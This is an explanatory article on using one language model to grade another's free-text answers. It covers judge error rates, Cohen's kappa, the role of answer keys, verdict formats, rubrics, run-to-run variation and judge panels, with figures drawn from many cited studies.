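# Using a Stronger Language Model to Judge Free-Text Answers, and When Its Scores Are Valid

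## What it means for one model to grade another's answers

LLM-as-a-judge is an evaluation method in which one large language model (LLM) grades answers written by another. Evaluators use it for free-text answers because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a short program can't check it as it would a multiple-choice letter or a bare number, and human graders are slow and expensive. The evaluator sends the judging model each question and answer with grading instructions, and often the correct answer too. The judging model returns either a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a number, and the average of these results becomes the score of the model that wrote the answers. Strictly, that score measures agreement with the judging model. How close it is to the share of answers that are true depends on what information the judging model was given and on how often, and in which direction,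 it errs.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) takes the question "What was the city of Beijing previously known as?" from a public question set that lists "Peking" as the answer. A model might write "Peking", "It used to be called Peking", or "Jicheng", an older name that is also right. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a listed one, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, so it accepts the first answer and rejects the other two.

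Word-overlap scores give partial credit, and they fail differently. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the answer's one- to four-word sequences occur in a reference text. ROUGE, which comes from work on summaries, counts how many of the reference text's words or sequences occur in the answer. If the reference text is "Beijing was previously known as Peking", the false answer "Beijing was previously known as Nanking" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83 on single-word ROUGE and about 0.76 on BLEU. Neither score gives extra weight to the word that decides whether the sentence is true. The correct answer "Jicheng" gets zero on both.

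This happens with real answers too. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, a 2026 paper, includes a question on the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a bone disorder. One model named the gene GNAS, and another named EXT1 and EXT2, the genes in the dataset's answer. The answer with the wrong gene overlapped more with the reference text because the two shared more generic phrasing.

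Exact match can greatly underrate a system. Kamalloo and colleagues had people check the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions, using a search engine. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human checking when it was given no examples. With examples, it scored 33.9% under exact match and 75.8% under human checking, which moved it ahead of the system that had led under exact match with 53.2%. Overlap metrics do better where answers are mostly names. On the text questions in *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset about local knowledge, BLEU and ROUGE correlated above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness.

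BLEU dates from 2002 and ROUGE from 2004. By 2020 researchers were fine-tuning models (training them further on a narrow task) to grade answers, and the TruthfulQA benchmark of 2021 included two such models. BEM, from 2022, was trained on human-labelled pairs of answers to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent. In 2023 researchers turned to general-purpose models, which needed only a prompt. Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT the question, the listed answer and the new answer, and asked whether the new one was correct. The same year Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the method and tested GPT-4 on chat replies. The early judges accepted many answers with invented details. Of 47 InstructGPT answers that people had rejected as unsupported, InstructGPT as judge accepted 30, BEM 18 and GPT-4 nine. Chandak,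 Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that even small recent models could match answers to a listed one about as consistently as two people agree with each other. They added that the same test would have been much less convincing two years earlier.

### Counting a judge's errors

The model under test is the candidate model, and the model that marks its answers is the judge. The answer key is the answer the evaluator gives the judge as correct; many papers call it the reference answer or gold answer. The true label is whether the candidate's answer meets the criterion, regardless of what the key contains. Evaluators can only estimate the true label, usually by asking qualified people but sometimes by computation. For example, *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, used a program to compare final answers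 to mathematics and multiple-choice questions with the known solutions.

Suppose a candidate model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly. The judge passes 95% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Truly correct | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| Judge fails | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it fails, here 40 of 800, or 5%. The judge's score for this candidate model is 82% and the true score is 80%, so the judge bias is +2 points. The bias is small only because most of the errors offset each other. If the judge had failed another 20 correct answers, the bias would have been zero despite the additional errors.

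The agreement rate is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. The judge agrees with the true labels on (760 + 140) / 1,000, or 90%, of the answers. That is only 10 percentage points higher than the rate for a judge that passes every answer unread, which would agree on 80% because 80% of the answers are correct.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance would produce,

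$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance agreement, $p_e$, is calculated from the share of "correct" labels, which is 82% for the judge and 80% for the true labels. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be "correct" for 0.82 × 0.80 = 65.6% of answers and "incorrect" for 0.18 × 0.20 = 3.6%, so $p_e$ is 0.692. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), about 0.68. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that passes everything, whose $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.80.

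Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers as well as on the judge. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, grades a stronger model that gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, agreement rises to about 94% but kappa falls to about 0.50. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) found the same effect in real data. When DeepSeek-V3 judged answers by Llama 3.1 70B, its kappa against the human majority was 0.90 on the AmbigQA question set but 0.46 on TriviaQA, where one class of answers dominated and raw agreement was still high. Kappas are therefore hard to compare across question sets without knowing the share of correct answers in each. Kappa is still informative within one set. On the same AmbigQA answers, a string check that accepts any answer containing a listed correct answer reached only 0.52.

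Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether a judge's errors mostly raise or lower the score. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, includes the full table of a judge's verdicts against human ones. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers, close to the rate for the invented judge above. But the legal judge failed 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because they were right but underspecified, and passed only about 3% of the answers that people rejected. Its verdicts give a score of 62.1%, while the human verdicts give 72.0%, so the judge's score has a bias of almost −10 points. Its kappa works out to about 0.74, which is higher than the invented judge's, even though the invented judge's score is only 2 points off.

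Exact match also leans toward failing correct answers, to an extreme degree. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that, in a sample of 141 answers with human labels, it failed 48 of the 115 correct answers and passed none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any response that contains a listed answer, failed only 19 correct answers but passed two wrong ones. Any grader faces some tradeoff between these two kinds of error, and of two graders with the same agreement rate, one can mostly fail correct answers while the other mostly passes wrong ones.

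Two more terms, reliability and validity, describe the measurement as a whole. Reliability is whether the judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same answer again. Validity is whether the score measures what it is said to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. In the example, suppose the evaluator runs the judge a second time and all 1,000 verdicts come out the same. The judge is perfectly reliable, but it has passed the same 60 wrong answers twice. The judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable too. As Feng and colleagues point out, averaging over several runs reduces only the random error.

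A judge can be reliable and still have a strong bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges choose the better of two answers and presented each pair in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, but Qwen favoured one position in about 69% of its choices and Gemini in about 62%. Other judges are less consistent when they repeat a grading. The judge in the medical study above had a test–retest coefficient of 0.69 on one of its question sets (1 would mean that repeated gradings coincide), so small differences in its scores should be read with caution.

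### Four arrangements, four meanings of "correct"

The example assumed the true labels were known. In practice, a judge does not have them, so evaluators use substitutes. Four are common, and the "accuracy" reported in a results table may be based on any of them.

Chandak and colleagues formalize grading against a human answer key. Let $A_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$, let $R$ be the candidate model's answer, and let $a$ be the key, which is one member of $A_Q$. The evaluator wants to know whether $R$ is in $A_Q$, but the judge only checks whether $R$ means the same as $a$, given $Q$. A grade of "correct" therefore means "equivalent to the key". The two tests give the same result if every correct answer is a rewording of $a$, but in the Beijing example, "Jicheng" is in $A_Q$ and does not mean the same as the key, "Peking".

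Human graders often work to the same narrow definition. The guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) tell annotators to count an answer as correct if it is semantically equivalent to one of the reference answers, and to count "December" as incorrect when "December 20" is required. High agreement with such annotators shows that the judge matches answers to keys well, but not that the keys are right or complete. Feng and colleagues had annotators fact-check a sample of answers from EVOUNA, a dataset whose labels record agreement with reference answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong. In that dataset, at least, a pass is a much more reliable sign that an answer is true than a fail is that it is false.

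**A judge with no key** receives only the question and the answer, and must decide from what it learned in training whether $R$ belongs to $A_Q$. "Correct" means that the judge model takes the answer to be true. It can now accept "Jicheng" if it learned the old name, but it can also accept a false answer if it lacks the knowledge to reject it. Chandak and colleagues measured the effect of removing the key on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-V3's chance-corrected agreement with the program's labels (Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa) was 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found in three languages that judges without a key tend to over-credit wrong answers, so their errors lean towards false acceptance.

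An answer key does not always make grading easier. Suppose the task is to draw a network of points that contains a loop. Checking an answer for a loop is simple. Checking whether it is the same network as the one in the key can be very hard, and it is the wrong test because infinitely many other networks are also correct.

**Answer keys written by a strong model.** Evaluators who lack human keys sometimes have a capable model answer the questions and use its answers as keys. The judge's prompt can look exactly as it would with a human key, so this arrangement is easy to miss. "Correct" then means "equivalent to the strong model's answer". When that answer is wrong, a judge that follows the key faithfully will fail a candidate model that gets the question right and pass one that repeats the mistake. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 keys that GPT-4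 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions of MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions. Fifteen were either wrong or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning.

An evaluator may test a small judge against a larger one. Large models are costly to run repeatedly, so developers train a small model on a large model's verdicts and then report how often the two agree. The large model is the reference judge, and the small judge's verdict counts as correct if it matches the reference judge's, whether or not the candidate's answer was true. If the reference judge passes a false answer, the small judge is marked correct for passing it too.

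*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge's agreement with the model that labelled its training data separately from its agreement with people. The judge checks step-by-step instructions for a critical failure, meaning a fault serious enough to stop a reader from reaching the goal. Chang, Lo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 73,000 annotations by GPT-5 and tested it on 200 examples that three people had labelled. It agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of the examples and with the human majority on 80.5%. GPT-5 itself agreed with the human majority on 83.0%. If the human majority was always right, treating the 90.5% as accuracy would overrate the small judge by ten percentage points.

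Developers don't have to stop at the first figure. *SAGE* (2026), whose judge grades relevance from 0 to 4, also trained a small model on a larger one, because the larger one cost 92 times as much to run. But its main criterion for the small model was kappa with human graders, with a target of at least 0.7.

These arrangements can also be combined. In Chang and colleagues' project, GPT-4.1 extracted the reference instructions from web pages and rewrote their goals. When the researchers later had the same model check whether the references were sound, it accepted 96.6% of them. GPT-5 then looked for critical failures using those references, and the small judge learned from GPT-5. A verdict of "no failure" therefore depends on a web page and three models, and the 200 human-labelled examples are the main evidence of how well such verdicts match human judgment.

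## How a grading call turns an answer into a score

Whatever standard the judge uses, a program has to build the prompt, extract a verdict from the judge's reply and combine the verdicts for all the questions into one score. The evaluator makes choices at each step, and some of them can change the final score by ten points or more.

### The prompt and the reply

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt used to grade short answers about Kiswahili and English. The prompt first gives the judge the role of an expert evaluator. It then instructs the judge to accept only answers on the list of expected answers, reject synonyms and paraphrases, and ignore differences in capitals, spacing and hyphens at either end. The question, the candidate's answer and the list follow, and in the last line the judge is asked whether the answer is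 correct. The judge returns true or false with a short justification.

Longer answers need looser rules. A typical prompt might ask the judge to compare the answer with the key and write one sentence of reasoning before giving a verdict. The judge would mark the answer correct if it gives the same information in any wording, and incorrect if it contradicts the key or misses the main point.

Such rules can allow a judge to either pass or fail a borderline answer. *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) includes questions about companies' climate reports, such as whether a company has identified significant ways to cut its emissions and, if so, what they are. Suppose the key for one company lists renewable electricity, electric vehicles and low-carbon steel, and the candidate model answers: "Yes, it will buy renewable electricity and switch to electric vans." A judge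 could pass the answer because it matches the key on two measures and contradicts nothing, or fail it because it omits low-carbon steel. If the evaluator adds a rule that every item in the key must appear, the answer fails, and so does every other answer with one item missing.

A program has to find the verdict in the reply, so the prompt also specifies the reply's format. The judge in *Climate Finance Bench* writes a single digit that stands for a label. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, ask for a number between a pair of tags. Lelièvre and colleagues use structured output, a setting that forces the reply into named fields. Some models still don't follow the format, so *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tests candidate judges first for readable output, and only then for correct verdicts.

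A written justification makes a verdict easier to inspect, but it can be false. Badshah and Sajjad asked a candidate model when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins. The model answered January 1, 2023, but the reference answer was November 24, 2024. The judge marked this answer correct and wrote that the date matched the information it had been given.

Evaluators also need a rule for text that the program can't read. Lelièvre and colleagues faced this problem with multiple-choice questions, where a program looks for the letter the candidate chose. On the English benchmark, it found no letter in 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 137 answers, and 95 of the other 103 were right. Leaving out the unreadable answers gives a score of 92.2%, and counting them as wrong would give 69.3%. When the researchers had a judge read them, the score was 94.2%. The same step lowered the score of a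 much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 53.6% to 48.9%, because only 15 of its 40 unreadable answers were right. Leaving out unreadable answers can therefore inflate a weak model's score. Evaluators must also decide how to count a judge's replies when the program can't read them.

### What each verdict format loses

A binary verdict gives the two-measure answer either full credit or none. The average is easy to interpret because it is the share of answers that the judge passed. But a fail could mean that the answer omitted one measure or invented all three. It could also mean that the model declined to answer, unless the evaluator adds a third verdict such as "not attempted".

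Graded levels keep some of this information, but the evaluator then has to decide what the middle level is worth. In *Climate Finance Bench*, people labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the same answers. The labels support three different scores:

| Credit for "incomplete" | Score from human labels | Score from Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 41.8% |
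| Half | 62.3% | 51.8% |
| Full | 71.8% | 61.8% |

The same verdicts give scores 20 points apart. Claude's scores are about ten points lower than the human graders' in every row. The middle label, "incomplete," was the least consistent. Of the 63 answers that the human graders called incomplete, Claude called 24 incomplete, 25 incorrect and 14 correct.

Mankour and colleagues compared the labels from three judge set-ups with a human grader's. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, matched the human label on 50.0% of answers when its prompt left out the question and on 54.2% when the prompt included it. Claude, with the question, matched on 68.7%. Merging "incomplete" with "correct" raises agreement to 82.4%, 84.8% and 83.9% respectively, which almost erases the differences and puts Llama with the question slightly ahead. The larger judge is therefore worth paying for only if the evaluator needs all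 three labels.

Ratings from 0 to 100 can be less precise than they look. McCabe and Huang ask the judge to rate how consistent an answer is with the key, and count the answer as correct if the rating is above 70. A judge that rates the two-measure answer by the share of the key it covers would give it 67, a fail, while a judge that takes off 25 points for an omission would give it 75, a pass. The cut-off also discards most of the detail, since 71 and 100 both become "correct". McCabe and Huang got much the same results when they repeated their analysis with a yes-or-no judge. They were using the verdicts to compare methods for detecting wrong answers, so this shows that the comparison did not depend much on the format. It is weaker evidence about whether either format labelled individual answers correctly.

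In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers. The two-measure answer would beat one that named a single measure and lose to one that named all three. One of two false answers can still win, so a win rate doesn't directly measure how many answers are correct. If the judge must choose, even a trivial difference counts as a full win. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that forced choices can overstate the evidence that one answer is better, compared with scoring each answer separately.

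Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, used both methods on a Tamil chat model. On 100 prompts, the judge preferred the released version on 52, an earlier version on 23, and neither on the rest. On a separate set of 50 prompts, the judge graded each reply as usable or not, and passed 25 replies from the released version and 24 from the earlier one. Most of the released version's failures were due to factual errors. The prompt sets differ, but Kumaresan and colleagues suggest that the released version improved more in how it answers than in factual knowledge.

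### Rubrics and score caps

A rubric divides the grade into parts and gives each part a weight. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues wrote one for 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or other driver compresses a capsule until the fuel inside fuses (*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, 2026). For conceptual questions, 60% of the grade is for making the required claims, 25% for factual correctness, 10% for causal explanation and 5% for relevance. Under these weights, the two-measure climate answer would get about 80 out of 100, with two thirds of the points for claims and full marks for the rest.

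An initial check gives zero to refusals, cut-off answers, empty replies and text that the program can't read. Programs check numerical answers against a tolerance and test whether algebraic expressions are equivalent, since equal expressions can look different, such as $\ln(a/b)$ and $-\ln(b/a)$. Three judges (GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Nemotron Ultra) then apply the rubric without knowing which model wrote the answer. The answer's final score is the median of their three scores. Each candidate model answers every question three times, and its benchmark score is the average over attempts and questions.

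Two caps can override the weights. If at least two of the three judges flag a critical physics error, such as a wrong equation, the answer can't score more than 40%, even if its final number is right. An answer with a correct value but an invalid or contradictory derivation can't score more than 70%.

The caps matter most on numerical questions, where the weights are 55% for the value, 15% for units, 20% for the method and 10% for assumptions and uncertainty. An answer with the right value and units and reasonable assumptions, but an invalid method, would score 80 on the weights alone. The cap on invalid derivations lowers that to 70, and if two judges consider the fault critical, the score is 40. An answer with a sound method and an arithmetic slip loses only the 55 points for the value and scores 45. The rubric can therefore rank a wrong value reached by a sound method above a correct value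 reached by an invalid one. A physicist may want that ranking, but an evaluator who only needs the number would want the opposite.

The caps also affect many of the results. Radha and colleagues report critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the candidate model. A model with critical errors in 58% of these answers could average at most about 65 on them, even if the rest were perfect (0.58 × 40 + 0.42 × 100 = 65.2). The top model's overall score of 69.2 is an average of capped partial credit, so it does not mean that 69% of its answers were correct.

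### Grading the same answers again

Even when the prompt, the format and the answers stay fixed, the score can change from one run to the next. Kumaresan and colleagues had a judge, Kimi K3, mark 100 replies by one version of their chat model as usable or not. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0. The judge marked 57 replies as usable on the first pass, then 46, 49 and 52 on three more passes over the same replies.

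Thirteen verdicts changed between the first and second passes, all on borderline replies. The total fell by 11, so 12 replies must have gone from usable to unusable and one the other way. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, the total would typically have moved by only three or four. The judge seems to have been stricter overall on the second pass. Selection may explain part of the drop, because this version had the largest first-pass lead in the early comparisons, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to fall on a repeat. Kumaresan and colleagues now report averages over several passes and treat differences of a few points on 100 prompts as unresolved.

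In other cases, changes in individual verdicts mostly cancel out in the total. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run at temperature 0 with the same version of the judge. The total moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Under criteria that put accuracy first, outcomes changed on a further 6.7 percentage points of prompts, and the total barely moved. A steady total is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are steady, which matters to anyone who uses them as training data or to find which questions a model gets wrong.

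When a grading call is repeated, the judge's verdict changes mostly in close cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature 0 on 50 pairs of answers. The verdict was the same in all ten runs for 40 of the pairs. For the other ten pairs, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured how close each case was using Jev, a model that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes on one question set, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. Another judge in the same paper, Luna, graded 82 cases twice and gave the same grade both times on 71.

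Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they will be identical. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0, Kimi K3 repeated 87% of its verdicts between the first two passes on the Tamil replies, and GPT-4.1 repeated 79% of its outcomes in Yorke's test. Small rounding differences between runs can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

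This noise matters when the evaluator wants to measure small differences. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 examples per task ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Those intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the usual gap between neighbours in the ranking. The paper recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

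### Repeats, swaps and panels

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to grade each answer several times and either average the verdicts or take the majority. The two methods can give different results. Suppose an answer is correct but so terse that the judge passes it only 40% of the time. Its average score over many runs will be about 0.4 of a point, but a majority vote will pass it 35% of the time with three runs and only 27% with nine. Adding votes makes the verdict more consistent, but in this case it also makes the wrong verdict more likely.

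Repeating a pairwise comparison doesn't remove position bias, so Kumaresan and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders. They scored each comparison +1 if the judge preferred the new version, −1 if it preferred the old one and 0 for a tie. If a judge always picks the first answer, its two scores cancel out. Swapping the order doesn't remove a preference that depends on the answer itself, such as when judges overrate an answer because it is long and fluent, which Badshah and Sajjad found sometimes happens.

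A panel of different models can correct one judge's peculiar mistakes. On one fusion answer, Mistral gave 100, while the other two judges found a critical physics error and gave 40. The median was 40, which Radha and colleagues considered right. An average would have been 60. For a yes-or-no verdict, if three judges each err on 10% of answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

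$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8% of the time. If all three err on the same answers, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Badshah and Sajjad graded Llama 3.1 70B's answers to TriviaQA with three judges, whose kappas against the human majority were 0.55, 0.44 and 0.30. Their combined verdict had a kappa of 0.68, higher than any single judge's, so at least some of their errors differed.

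Badshah and Sajjad call the third judge only when the first two disagree. For yes-or-no verdicts, this gives the same result as a full vote of three, because a third judge can't outvote two that agree. If the first two disagree on 20% of answers, grading takes an average of 2.2 calls per answer instead of three. Their first two judges disagreed on up to 20.3% of answers on TriviaQA and up to 44.3% on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events, so the method saves fewer calls on harder material.

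High agreement within a panel is encouraging only if the judges could have made different mistakes. Each pair of fusion judges agreed on 82% to 88% of critical-error flags. If these are plain agreement rates, the three judges split on more than a fifth of the answers, and at least one of them was wrong each time. Radha and colleagues also checked 30 judgments themselves, three on each of ten questions, and agreed with all of them. Ten questions are too few to show how often all three judges are wrong together.

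The effect of adding judges can be written down. Suppose there are $k$ judges, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding judges to the panel shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.3, three judges reduce the variance to 53% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can bring it below 30%. The variance does not include any bias that all the judges share, such as general strictness, and averaging does not reduce that bias.

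Shared errors can come from the judges themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes two quite different kinds of judge as wrong "in the same places". Shared errors can also come from the materials that every judge receives. Lelièvre and colleagues used three judges from different companies, and all three agreed on 97.0% of the short answers about Kiswahili and 92.1% of those about English. During development, however, some lists of expected answers lacked a valid synonym. Judges following the strict prompt would all reject that synonym, so a vote among them would reject it too. The researchers noticed the gaps because many candidate models kept giving the same unlisted answer.

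## What the answer key does to the verdict

A judge can decide whether an answer is correct by using the answer key in its prompt or what it learned in training. For example, if the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, a judge with no key has to rely on what it learned about the story, while a judge with the key "Shere Khan" only has to compare the answer with that name. If the key gives a wrong name, a judge that never learned the story will apply the key and fail every correct answer, but a judge that did learn it could grade by either the key or its training. The same conflict arises when the key is right and what the judge learned is wrong or out of date.

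### Questions the judge can and can't answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge's own knowledge matters. They had financial professionals write 160 questions with full worked answers, which took about an hour per question. One question is about the 2023 expense on a two-year telephone lease that starts in April, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The correct answer is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the $21,000 total spread evenly over two years, although the company has paid only $3,000 by December. They added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the keys. Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of responses without a clear majority verdict from the analysis.

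Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each judge worked with no key, with its own answer as the key, or with the human-written key. In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The experts had already graded the judges' own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts on these pairs.

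| Judge | Judge's own answer | No key | Own answer as key | Human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
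| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a key, every judge did much worse on the questions it couldn't answer. Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. The human key made up most of the difference, and nearly all of it for Llama. A judge's own answer couldn't replace the human key, because on these questions that answer was wrong. GPT-4o's kappa was lower with its own answer than with no key, although the margins of error overlap.

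When the judges marked single responses as correct or incorrect, the pattern was similar. On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa was 0.16 with no key, 0.13 with its own answer and 0.81 with the human key. On questions it could answer, its kappa with the human key was only 0.59. This difference may arise because the two groups of questions have different mixes of right and wrong responses, which affects kappa. It probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o is a better judge of questions it can't answer. The pairs avoid this problem because each contains one correct and one incorrect response.

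The human graders also had the human-written key, so when the judge received it too, some of its agreement with them came from using the same key. This probably matters little here, because the professionals wrote the questions to have only one right answer, but it would matter more for questions with several right answers.

Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge answers better with human keys than GPT-4o could without them. An evaluator with a limited budget therefore has a reason to pay for good keys before paying for a larger judge. Relying on a strong judge without good keys is risky on difficult benchmarks. Evaluators write these benchmarks to find out what the strongest models can't do, so they contain many questions that the judge can't answer either.

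### Grading without a key

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, whose judges gave wrong answers too much credit when they had no key, first tested what each judge knew about the task, then added the correct answer to the prompt and varied its position. In some settings, adding it reversed as many as 85% of the judge's verdicts. Where people had graded the same answers, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to the human grades. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with keys before trusting a judge to work without them.

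Numerical ratings without a key have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

A judge that sees only a reply may have no way to detect an error in it. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), someone wanted to know how much people typically pay to build an upper storey onto their home. The system retrieved three relevant passages but replied that they were not detailed enough to give a figure. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. On the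 set of answers that this example comes from, the most capable judge scored lower without the passages than a mid-tier judge did with them.

Judges without a key can also be too strict. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested both kinds of error on questions about perovskite solar cells, which use a family of crystalline materials to absorb light. A program computed the answer key for 755 questions from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Some answers are a figure from one paper, and others are a count, a median or a trend across many papers. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were correct. Each of the three judges graded the answers three times, first with the key and a tolerance for rounding, then with the passages and database queries the system had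 used, and finally with only the question and answer.

| Judge | Material provided | Kappa | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
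| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.25 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Without a key, Claude slightly overstated the accuracy, even though its false rejection rate was nearly three times its false acceptance rate. Almost 80% of the answers were wrong, so even a small false acceptance rate meant that many wrong answers passed. Qwen3-14B's score with the key was too high for the same reason. Passing 10.3% of the wrong answers added 8.2 points to the reported accuracy, while failing 16.6% of the correct ones removed only 3.4. Even with the key, the Qwen judges made many more errors than Claude, since a weak judge can misapply a correct key.

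With the retrieved material, Claude marked a third of the correct answers wrong. It also passed some incorrect answers, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel out, so the 20.8% it reported looks almost exactly right.

Retrieved passages helped the two Qwen judges somewhat and barely helped Claude. A judge received at most eight passages, about 2,400 words in total, which is too little to confirm a median taken from hundreds of papers. On comparisons between materials and on trends over time, Claude's kappa was at most 0.09 without the key and at least 0.90 with it. Claude also had trouble with questions about a single paper, passing 30.0% of the wrong answers with the passages and 35.0% without them. A paper may report efficiencies for its best cell, for control cells and for other designs, and a judge can't always tell from an excerpt which of these a figure of 16.5% refers to.

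Claude had the most trouble spotting wrong answers from the system that queried the device database. Without the answer key or the queries, it passed 46.6% of them, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. It put the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. When Claude could see the queries and their results, it caught some mistakes, such as a mean calculated instead of a median, but it still passed 26.0% of the wrong answers. With the key, it passed 0.8%.

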